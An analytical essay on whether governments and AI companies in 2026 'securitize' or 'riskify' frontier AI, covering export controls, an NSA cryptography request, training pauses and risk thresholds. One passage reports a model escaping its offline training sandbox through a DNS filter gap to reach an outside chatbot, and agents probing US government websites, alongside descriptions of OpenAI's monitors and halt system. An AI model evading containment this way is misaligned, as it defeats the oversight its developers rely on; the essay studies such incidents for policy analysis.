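President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

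In the order, Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but introduces "new national security considerations", and he promised not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. He did not say that the nation's survival was at stake, and a president who believed it was would be unlikely to reassure the companies building AI. The order also broke no rules. Section 3(c) states that the order does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, and an article in Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute.

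Much of the order is a fuller form of riskification than the companies practice, because it aims to make the society in danger less vulnerable. It told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better cyber defenses, and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats the government's test as the foundation a workable mandatory system would need.

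The secrecy is harder to fit into this reading. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether companies can still share models with foreign governments. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain the framework. There are good reasons to hide the details of a hacking test, but it is much less obvious why the public should not know which companies the rules apply to. A standing regulator would normally have to publish that information.

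### Eighteen days of export controls

The Commerce Department acted ten days after Trump signed the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter on June 12 forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

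Commerce's export controls directive to Anthropic is the best candidate for an exceptional measure. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a company that it now needs a license to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductors for China, but considers the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls it an unprecedented use of export control law.

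Whether Commerce broke a rule depends on whether using a model counts as exporting it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets Commerce require licenses for specific exports. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the second provision concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country and named no military use.

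The essay then turns to "deemed exports". Under Commerce's regulations, an American company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's files or source code. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the regulations do not treat sharing a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

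A company challenged the directive in court on June 23, and a week later Commerce lifted the controls. On the available arguments, Lutnick probably went beyond what the regulations allow. But officials who exceed their legal authority usually believe, or at least say, that they are applying the law. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to. He was claiming an ordinary power, whereas a securitizing actor would more typically have claimed that the danger was too urgent for a review.

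The claim about survival is missing. Lutnick's letter cited national security without explaining the danger, and the administration made no public case for its decision, as News Times (2026) reported. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. From what the company had seen, this involved asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the problem sound small, but officials offered no rival account. Their silence fits poorly with the idea of a securitizing move as a speech act addressed to an audience.

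Many of those who did react rejected the measure. The Miami Herald reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) described the directive as a significant new application of export controls that raised important questions for the whole industry. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against restricting access to advanced models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed it, so its compliance does not show that it accepted the reasons for the order.

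The restrictions ended through negotiation. Lutnick first let Mythos 5 return on a limited basis, saying that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

Some observers suspect that fear had little to do with the government's action. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that the government was continuing a feud that began when Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of its models. The Department of War had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Securitization theory does not require a speaker to be sincere, so a feud alone would not rule out securitization, but it would explain why nobody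 tried to persuade an audience.

The longer-term effect may matter more than the 18 days. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it in stages. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight will not see such a request as entirely optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the voluntary program was in practice an involuntary licensing system, and Conner and the Center for American Progress later reached similar conclusions. If they are right, officials have used one disputed letter to obtain a power that Trump expressly declined to create in his order.

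### The request to pause cryptography research

The reported events of late 2026 involve even less public persuasion. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 3 account in *The New York Times*, which cited people familiar with the matter. They said the NSA had asked the two companies to halt research on cryptography and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. By December 4, neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this.

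VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that protects encrypted data. They had not broken modern encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

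The grammar of threats is easier to recognize here because there is a foreign adversary, a secret that must not get out, and a demand to stop. Encryption also protects banks, hospitals and military communications, so an official could argue without much exaggeration that a state depends on it. It is unknown whether anyone at the NSA argued this, or in what words.

The companies appear to have accepted part of the claim. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on December 5, they said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They announced no pause and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer outside the companies, argued for careful disclosure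 but against slowing the research, because discoveries would not stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

No rule has clearly been broken. A government agency is allowed to ask a company for a favor, and the company can keep its research to itself. The NSA also issued a public warning and guidelines for upgrading encryption, which is standard riskification because it makes the people in danger less vulnerable. VandeHei's report that the agency had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models is more serious. The power to reject a model is very close to the preclearance that section 3(c) says the order does not authorize. If companies submit only because they fear another letter like Lutnick's, this would be an exceptional measure with a small, secret audience. For now, the claim rests on one journalist's account, which doesn't name the models or give the reasons for rejecting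 them.

### A ban bill and a "national emergency"

In Congress, by contrast, some members have made strong claims about the threat from AI, but no measures have followed yet. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again called for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

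Only the president can declare a national emergency with legal force, so the speech gave nobody new powers. It was a nearly textbook securitizing move, combining a warning of urgent danger with a demand for drastic action. Its intended audience, Congress, has not accepted it. The bill has not passed, and in November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

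Sanders's bill would not necessarily securitize AI even if it passed, because he is seeking an extreme outcome through ordinary legislation. Legislatures regularly ban things, as the EU did with social scoring, and a ban that goes through committee hearings, amendments and a vote in both chambers has followed the normal rules. A permanent department is also a typical product of riskification. The pause is closer to an emergency measure, but Congress can normally impose one by statute without breaking any rules.

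### Claims without measures, and measures without claims

None of these cases clearly meets the strict definition of a completed securitization. The extinction statement and Sanders's speech are securitizing moves, but no audience has granted exceptional powers in response. Lutnick's directive was probably an exceptional measure, but no public claim about survival preceded it. The cryptography request might have every element, but it is not yet clear what the NSA told the companies or whether they felt free to refuse.

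Someone who believes that governments are securitizing AI can answer that the audience was inside the government, since the theory allows for small elite audiences. But the lack of an interagency review suggests that this audience was very small in June. If a minister's immediate colleagues are a large enough audience, almost any executive decision could count as securitization.

Hansen's account of routine securitization supports the view better. American officials have told Congress for decades that foreign adversaries must not obtain certain technologies, and Congress has written this belief into export law. Lutnick therefore only had to place a new product in an existing category, without persuading anyone that a threat existed. Jade Leung's 2019 dissertation, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite, similarly predicted that states would restrict AI developers through measures such as export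 controls.

On this reading, Washington securitized foreign access to sensitive technology long ago, and in June it extended that securitization to two AI models. The directive's wording fits this reading, since an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had found a way to exclude only foreigners. If the administration had regarded the model itself as a mortal danger, it would have had little reason to exempt 340 million Americans. The wording also fits Sears's prediction that national claims prevail, although export law may simply have been the only tool Lutnick had.

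## The case that risk management contains its own emergencies

Export control normally works slowly, through lists and licenses, but in June 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick used it to cut off two AI models in one evening. Some scholars think an official can declare an emergency and manage a risk in the same act. They argue that risk management produces its own emergencies, which officials can justify with the same uncertainty that justifies building a sea wall.

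### The travel ban and the border wall

Corry had expected riskification to lead to precaution and long-term programs. William Clapton, an international relations scholar at UNSW Sydney, replied that governments have repeatedly used risk to justify exceptional measures. He took two examples from Donald Trump's first presidency and made the argument in an article that appeared online in December 2020, then in a book on the same cases.

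In January 2017 Trump barred citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries from entering the United States for 90 days. He argued that officials could not tell which travelers might be dangerous and should keep out the whole group until they could, so he did not have to point to a plot. A later version had no time limit, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2018. In February 2019 Congress refused most of the money Trump wanted for a wall on the Mexican border. He declared a national emergency and used emergency power to move money from the military's construction budget to the wall, which was a permanent precaution.

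If talk of risk can lead to exceptional measures, as talk of threats can, then those measures cannot distinguish the two. Clapton therefore proposes to distinguish them by certainty and time. A threat is known and close, while a risk may or may not happen later.

Clapton's test is hard to apply to an AI model. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, and less than four weeks later it was sure the model had. By then the ability was certain and present, but nobody knew whether or when someone would use it in an attack. Under the test, Astra is therefore a threat if judged by its ability but a risk if judged by the possible attack.

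By Corry's definition, Trump was securitizing immigration in both American cases, whatever vocabulary his officials used. Both policies targeted outsiders, and Corry had excluded exceptional measures against threatening outsiders from riskification. This answer is consistent, but if an analyst classifies every exceptional measure as securitization, no evidence could show that risk management leads to emergencies. Clapton's cases therefore don't refute Corry's definition, but they weaken the expectation that people who reason in terms of risk will keep to the rules. The wall is the stronger evidence against that expectation because Trump overrode a spending decision that belonged to Congress, whereas the travel ban relied on a statute that already gave presidents wide power to exclude foreigners.

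### Precaution against terrorism

Rens van Munster compared securitization and risk management in *Logics of Security* (2005), a paper on the war on terror. In his account, securitization divides friends from enemies and calls for exceptional decisions, while risk management sorts populations by how dangerous their members might become and monitors them through administrative routine. In 2007, Claudia Aradau and van Munster explained in *Governing Terrorism Through Risk* how this routine can lead to drastic measures.

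Their explanation starts from what happens when risk managers run out of numbers. An insurer can price car accidents because there are millions of them. After September 11, 2001, terrorism seemed to combine unlimited damage with a probability that nobody could calculate. The sociologist Ulrich Beck thought that dangers like this escaped the usual methods of calculation and insurance. Aradau and van Munster pointed out that governments went on managing them anyway, by taking precautions. They identified four elements in this kind of precaution:

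- Officials assume that the damage would be serious and irreversible.
- They plan for the worst case.
- They aim for zero risk.
- They put the burden of proof on whoever claims that something, or someone, is harmless.

A factory owner can meet the burden of proving that a chemical is safe, but a suspect can hardly prove that he will never commit a crime. Putting that burden on suspects can lead to preventive detention and mass surveillance, even if officials only ever speak of risk.

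AI companies' safety frameworks contain three of the four elements. OpenAI worries about thousands of deaths, testers try to draw out the worst that a model can do, and Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not show that they were unnecessary. The missing element is a demand for zero risk, since OpenAI released Astra knowing that it would comply with some forbidden requests. This element probably matters most, because it stops people from weighing a danger against anything else. It also matters that the burden of proof falls on a company and concerns its product, since drug makers have carried the same burden for decades and nobody calls that a state of exception.

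### Why Corry and Wæver keep the concepts apart

Corry separated riskification from securitization mainly to help analysts notice change. If governments had replaced emergencies with permanent risk management, scholars who used one word for both could not describe the shift. They would also have to be as suspicious of a flood plan as of martial law, even though a flood plan does not take away anyone's right to vote or protest.

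Wæver's reason has more to do with history. Hobson and Corry explain that he saw the grammar of security as a product of the 1940s, when governments, above all the American one, replaced ministries of war with institutions for "national security", and of the Cold War that followed. Wæver took the concept as it worked in the 1990s and made a deliberately simple model of it. His warning about "environmental security" depends on that narrow model and would be useless if the concept were broad enough to include insurance and building codes.

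But a grammar with a history can change, though slowly, so risk and threat could have been separate in 1998 and have grown together since. Corry himself has come to take that possibility seriously. In 2022 Wæver and three colleagues published *Translations of Security*, a book about how people renegotiate security when they apply it to new problems.

### Risks in the place of threats

Hobson and Corry (2023) examine research on existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential for a good future. They find that most researchers in this field treat risks as plain facts and security as an obvious good, without considering the political effects of using either term. Sears at least used an explicit theory, the Copenhagen School's.

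In securitization theory, urgency comes from a threat. Hobson and Corry observe that the study of existential risk now gives risks this role, even when they are uncertain and distant. Risks then permit emergency measures as threats do, but without the prospect that the measures will end. They fear a politics of "total risk-security" that spreads into everything. They add that whoever defines humanity and chooses how to protect it gains a great deal of power, which may serve the interests of the strongest states.

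One example is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been harmless or mixed blessings, but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, one person out of billions would be enough to destroy a city, so the police would have to stop every attempt. Bostrom considers what this would take, including having everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones while software screens the recordings for signs of danger.

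Bostrom's argument is second-order in Corry's sense. He attributes the world's vulnerability to conditions rather than to an enemy: policing has gaps, global governance is weak and people want many different things. Yet the remedy is more intrusive than most wartime emergency measures, and it would have to last forever. Hobson and Corry say that Bostrom advocates such measures, which slightly overstates his position. He argued that something like them might be necessary if his hypothesis is true, and he discussed how they could go wrong.

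The warning is premature as a description of current AI policy. Hobson and Corry mention that the British prime minister's office first acknowledged an existential risk from AI in May 2023. Then came the Bletchley Park summit and a scientific report that recommends no policies, and no government has built anything like Bostrom's system in response to AI. The paper also gives less help than they might expect to scholars who want to abandon the distinction between risk and threat, because Hobson and Corry need a separate concept for each to describe a risk taking the place of a threat.

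### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Accounts of how AI could destroy civilization seem to differ in the same way that threats differ from risks. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one. In the decisive version, a superintelligent AI with a harmful goal causes one abrupt disaster. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

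Kasirzadeh illustrates the slow version with a story set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has left people unable to agree on basic facts, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Hackers have turned household devices into weapons, and constant surveillance has made citizens distrust their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets collapse and riots break out. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

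Kasirzadeh compares the two paths using systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance starts, spreads through connected parts and grows until the whole system changes state. On one path, a superintelligence is the single source of disturbance and has access to almost everything. Each computer it seizes makes it better at seizing the next, and nothing counteracts this. The accumulative path has several sources, each affecting only some institutions, and the damage comes from their effects reinforcing one another.

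Kasirzadeh distinguishes catastrophes by how many causes they have and how fast they unfold, while Corry's distinction is about which part of the causal story people decide to act on. The two distinctions match only partly. A superintelligence pursuing a harmful goal is a direct cause of harm, much like an army at the border, and the weakened institutions of 2040 are conditions of possibility. But the superintelligence can spread only because modern infrastructure is so densely connected, which is a condition, and the slow collapse also needs a direct cause, the attack on the power grids. Every disruption that weakened society on the way, from mass unemployment to identity theft, had direct causes too. A government could securitize the slow catastrophe by blaming it on a foreign power, or riskify the sudden one by licensing large computing centers.

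Kasirzadeh's recommendations also combine risk management with emergency measures. For decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative catastrophe, the recommendation is a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do. Both are standing programs, and both would have to keep emergency measures ready. Nuclear inspectors follow a timetable for years so that somebody can act quickly if they find a secret weapons program, and central banks lend huge sums within days during a crash. These recommendations are the best support in Kasirzadeh's paper for the idea that risk management contains emergencies, although it does not follow that the emergency measures break any rules.

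The accumulative hypothesis includes a reason for restraint. Kasirzadeh counts surveillance and the loss of trust among the causes of collapse, so Bostrom's recording devices would add to the danger. Without this reason, the hypothesis might seem to invite the limitless security politics that worries Hobson and Corry, because almost any harm from AI could contribute to the collapse.

### Thresholds as planned emergencies

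A capability threshold sets in advance when normal development has to change and what the developer must do then. One could call that an emergency planned without a known date, and American law has something similar. When Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border, he used procedures that Congress had set in 1976 and spending powers that it had attached to them. If an emergency declared under a statute still counts as an emergency, then perhaps a halt made under a safety framework does too.

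An emergency declaration frees the person who makes it from rules, so a president can use one to spend money that Congress withheld. Declaring that a model has crossed a risk threshold instead adds rules for whoever declares it. Once OpenAI rates a model Critical, for instance, its stricter duties begin during development. A chief executive who wanted more freedom would therefore have reason to avoid making that declaration.

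A better argument for the comparison is that, however detailed a framework is, people at the company still have to decide that a model has crossed the threshold, and the framework may not cover what happens. The Copenhagen School's idea of security draws partly on the jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. OpenAI's framework fell short the first time the company faced a Critical model. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The planned procedure did not cover everything the company thought it had to do, so the company improvised the rest.

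### OpenAI stops its training

OpenAI had started improvising right after its models broke into Hugging Face. It stopped its frontier models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access on its research clusters. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could safely resume. Later it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company reported great cost and delay to its research.

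OpenAI then turned part of this reaction into a standing rule. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and must otherwise pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as an order to stop immediately, while OpenAI wrote only that the teams "are expected to" do so. Under both descriptions, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to continue, as it does in precaution against terrorism. This is the nearest thing to Bostrom's surveillance system, but it monitors AI models on their owner's computers, so no citizen loses any privacy.

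A real incident tested the rule on September 20. OpenAI was training a model to answer research questions by searching a stored copy of the web, with no connection to the live internet. The model found a gap in the filter on domain name lookups, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

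OpenAI apparently broke its own rule about stopping quickly that day, missing the deadline by about two hours. Securitization theory does not account for this, because the rules required more forceful action than anyone took.

Several days after stopping the affected run, OpenAI suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It announced the wider pause hours after disclosing on September 25 that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), is a clear example of risk reasoning. The company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Because that assumption was false, the safety case no longer justified continuing. OpenAI would resume once it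 had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system again to look for other gaps. It abandoned the model involved and planned a fresh run with better alignment training. Aviation authorities reason in the same way when they ground an aircraft type because one aircraft has a fault that the others may share.

It is less clear that OpenAI was following a rule when it did this. OpenAI first argued on September 28, in the middle of the pause, that developers should need safety documents to continue a frontier training run, and it was still writing the framework that would make this its regular practice. It was acting on an unfinished rule, but it was not breaking one, because a company may stop training its own models whenever it likes. This makes it hard to find exceptional measures in company pauses generally. Even a company that panicked and shut down everything for a year would break hardly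 any ordinary rules, except perhaps in its contracts with customers.

Most of the other signs point to riskification. OpenAI published an account of the incident, set conditions for ending the pause and ended it in less than two weeks. It did not say that anyone's survival was at stake. No government audience was ready to grant extraordinary powers, either. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that Trump had just agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

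Condon also reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops and new problems emerge, which favors the other side. A company that plans for repeated shutdowns has made emergencies part of its routine, much as Clapton, Aradau and van Munster would predict. But each shutdown restricts OpenAI itself, while the emergencies in their examples restricted travelers and suspects.

OpenAI has since built a permanent central halt system for such moments, which *Control Room* describes as connected to every job in which a research model produces output. If the system itself fails, the models stop too. Railways have used the same principle since the 19th century, with air brakes that engage when the pressure in the line drops. Carrying equipment for emergencies does not put a train in a permanent state of emergency. Had OpenAI's system existed and worked in September, it could have cut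 the model off within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the run need not have gone on for hours after the alert. Scholars who see risk management as a source of emergencies tend to neglect the possibility that better preparation can make emergencies smaller.

### A delay and a request for a waiver

Anthropic's pause is harder to describe as an emergency of any kind. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continued.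 As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

No ordinary rule prevented the delay, and no published trigger seems to have required it. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had even dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The delay was a safety margin that the company chose for itself, which fits riskification, or arguably ordinary politics, since Anthropic was trading some speed for some safety. The trade was also small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company's pause does little if a rival is close behind, which is why Amodei had also sought something that no company can give itself.

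Earlier in 2026 Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that AI companies could talk to each other about safety. This would be an exception to an existing law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. An agreement to hold back better products is close to what that law was written to prevent, so companies that agree to stop training together may be acting illegally, even though any of them could legally stop alone. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver, though OpenAI later called for collective action among the companies and for government measures to help them coordinate.

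When a company asks the government to excuse it from a binding rule because of a danger, the request has the form of a securitizing move, with the company as the actor and the government as the audience. Amodei's request was more modest than that form suggests, because he asked before acting and wanted the waiver to cover only talks about safety. Exemptions from antitrust law are also fairly common. American farmers have been allowed to market their crops jointly since 1922, even when there is no emergency. But the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, protects companies that coordinate under government supervision for national defense, and officials used it in 2020 to organize medical supplies during the pandemic. An AI waiver could follow either precedent. The companies would have the same conversations in both cases, but a permanent statute with public conditions would belong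 to riskification, while a temporary order that officials justified by a threat to the nation would look much more like an exceptional measure.

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal antitrust exemption. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators, which would leave the rule in force and clarify what companies may already discuss. If guidance is enough for useful cooperation on safety, companies don't need an exemption. Otherwise, the case for one will depend on how large the danger is and whether anyone other than the companies can verify it.

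## Whether the risk can be measured, and who decides how much is acceptable

Fire insurers can estimate what next year's fires will cost because they have records of the thousands of buildings that burn down every year. Nobody has comparable records of disasters caused with frontier AI. Riskification in Corry's sense does not require such records. But legislators and companies who require a risk to be "acceptable" assume that somebody can assess the danger and that people can tolerate some level of it. If they are wrong about either, a company that calls its risk acceptable is only giving an opinion, and it has few grounds to object when a minister acts on a different one.

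### From a capability to an expected harm

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, depends on attackers and safeguards as well as on the model. A small calculation, with all numbers invented for illustration, shows how much this matters.

Suppose a model that answers every question gives a novice a 1% chance of making and releasing a dangerous pathogen, which the novice could not have done otherwise. Suppose also that such an attack kills 10,000 people on average. The expected number of deaths per year is then:

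people who try × share who get past the safeguards × 0.01 × 10,000

| People who try each year | Share the safeguards stop | Expected attacks per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.001 | 10 |
| 200 | 99% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.05 | 500 |
| 200 | 50% | 1 | 10,000 |

The model is equally capable in every row, but the expected harm in the last row is 1,000 times that in the first. If a government tolerated at most 100 expected deaths a year, the developer could release the model only in the first case. In the second, it would have to improve its safeguards to stop 99.5% of attackers. If somebody stole the model and removed the safeguards, even ten attackers would bring the expected deaths to 1,000.

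It is hard to estimate both how many people would try to make a pathogen and how often safeguards would stop them. Police do not know how many would try if it became easier, and the few past attempts are a poor guide because it used to be so difficult. Tests of safeguards usually count requests rather than attackers. If a model refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests, as GPT-6 Astra did in testing, and every attempt has the same independent chance of success, someone who tries ten times has about a 59% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a patient attacker learns from each refusal and OpenAI may close the account after the third attempt. An attacker would also need much more than one forbidden answer to make a working weapon.

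Expected deaths per year do not show how many people could die at once. In the first row, ten expected deaths a year means one attack every thousand years that kills 10,000 people. Many would consider this worse than ten accidents a year that each kill one person. A government could reasonably set a stricter limit for disasters that kill thousands at once, but evaluators cannot determine the right limit by testing a model.

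### How nuclear regulators set a limit

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, a government agency commonly decides how much risk is acceptable by weighing the technology's benefits against its potential harm. Companies then have to show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors keep checking.

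The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets numerical limits on risk. A plant's operator must show that the chance of reactor failure, measured as core damage, is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that the chance of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. The United States has about 95 power reactors, so if each only just met the first limit, about one would be expected to suffer core damage each century.

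Engineers can check such a figure without waiting 10,000 years. They divide an accident into steps, such as a pump that fails and a backup generator that does not start, estimate the probability of each step from maintenance records, and combine the results. The result can still be wrong. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American limit, although the comparison is rough because the count includes a Soviet design that no American regulator would have licensed.

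*Regimes of Fractured Objectivity* argues that modern risk governance depends on the useful fiction that safety can be an objective fact. Institutions turn complex hazards into standard measures that look decisive and easy to audit. This works well enough for most technologies because their uncertainties are limited, but it fails where the stakes are extreme and experience provides little feedback, because small choices in a calculation then have outsized effects on the result.

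Some dangers from frontier AI are easier to measure than others. Criminals attack computer networks every day, so investigators can compare their estimates with real losses. Biological attacks are very rare, but scientists know a good deal about how diseases spread. There is almost no data on models escaping human control and doing lasting damage. A single verdict on whether "AI risk" is measurable would therefore be misleading, and a government could sensibly use numerical limits for some of these dangers but not others.

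British nuclear regulation also shows that a limit can work without relying mainly on numbers. According to Behrens and Özcan, the Office for Nuclear Regulation puts less weight on numerical thresholds and judges each plant individually. The operator submits a safety case and must show that reducing the risk further would cost far more than the benefit justifies. AI developers could make this kind of argument today, but there is no equivalent regulator to review it and, if necessary, refuse a license.

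### What twelve companies promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compares companies' written promises with the standards of older industries. It scores twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four dimensions, and gives reasons and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores. The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion.

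| Dimension | What it covers | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Classifying known risks, looking for unknown ones and working out how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a tolerable level of risk and turning it into measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
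| Risk governance | Deciding who makes decisions, who checks them and what outsiders learn | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18% and the overall peer ceiling 54%.

In the method that Stelling and colleagues use as their benchmark, a company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then pairs measurements of the danger with measurements of the safeguards. In the invented example with 200 attackers, a company that accepts 100 expected deaths a year would commit to stopping 99.5% of attackers once a model gives novices a 1% chance of success. An outsider could check that commitment, but all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

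Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of dangers. For loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do, rather than safeguards. Independent oversight was also rare. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

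The peer ceiling is highest for governance and lowest for analysis. One possible reason, according to the study, is that companies can copy governance from other industries, while methods for analyzing AI risk are still being developed. If so, the lack of established methods excuses only part of the poor result. Banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and an AI company can appoint them without first solving any scientific problem.

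The percentages call for some caution. The benchmark comes largely from an earlier framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. Someone who rejects the comparison with nuclear power and aviation would choose different criteria. The scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. They are also a year old, and several companies have rewritten their frameworks since. But the complaint about vague commitments still applies. In the Astra case, for example, OpenAI's framework can be read in two ways.

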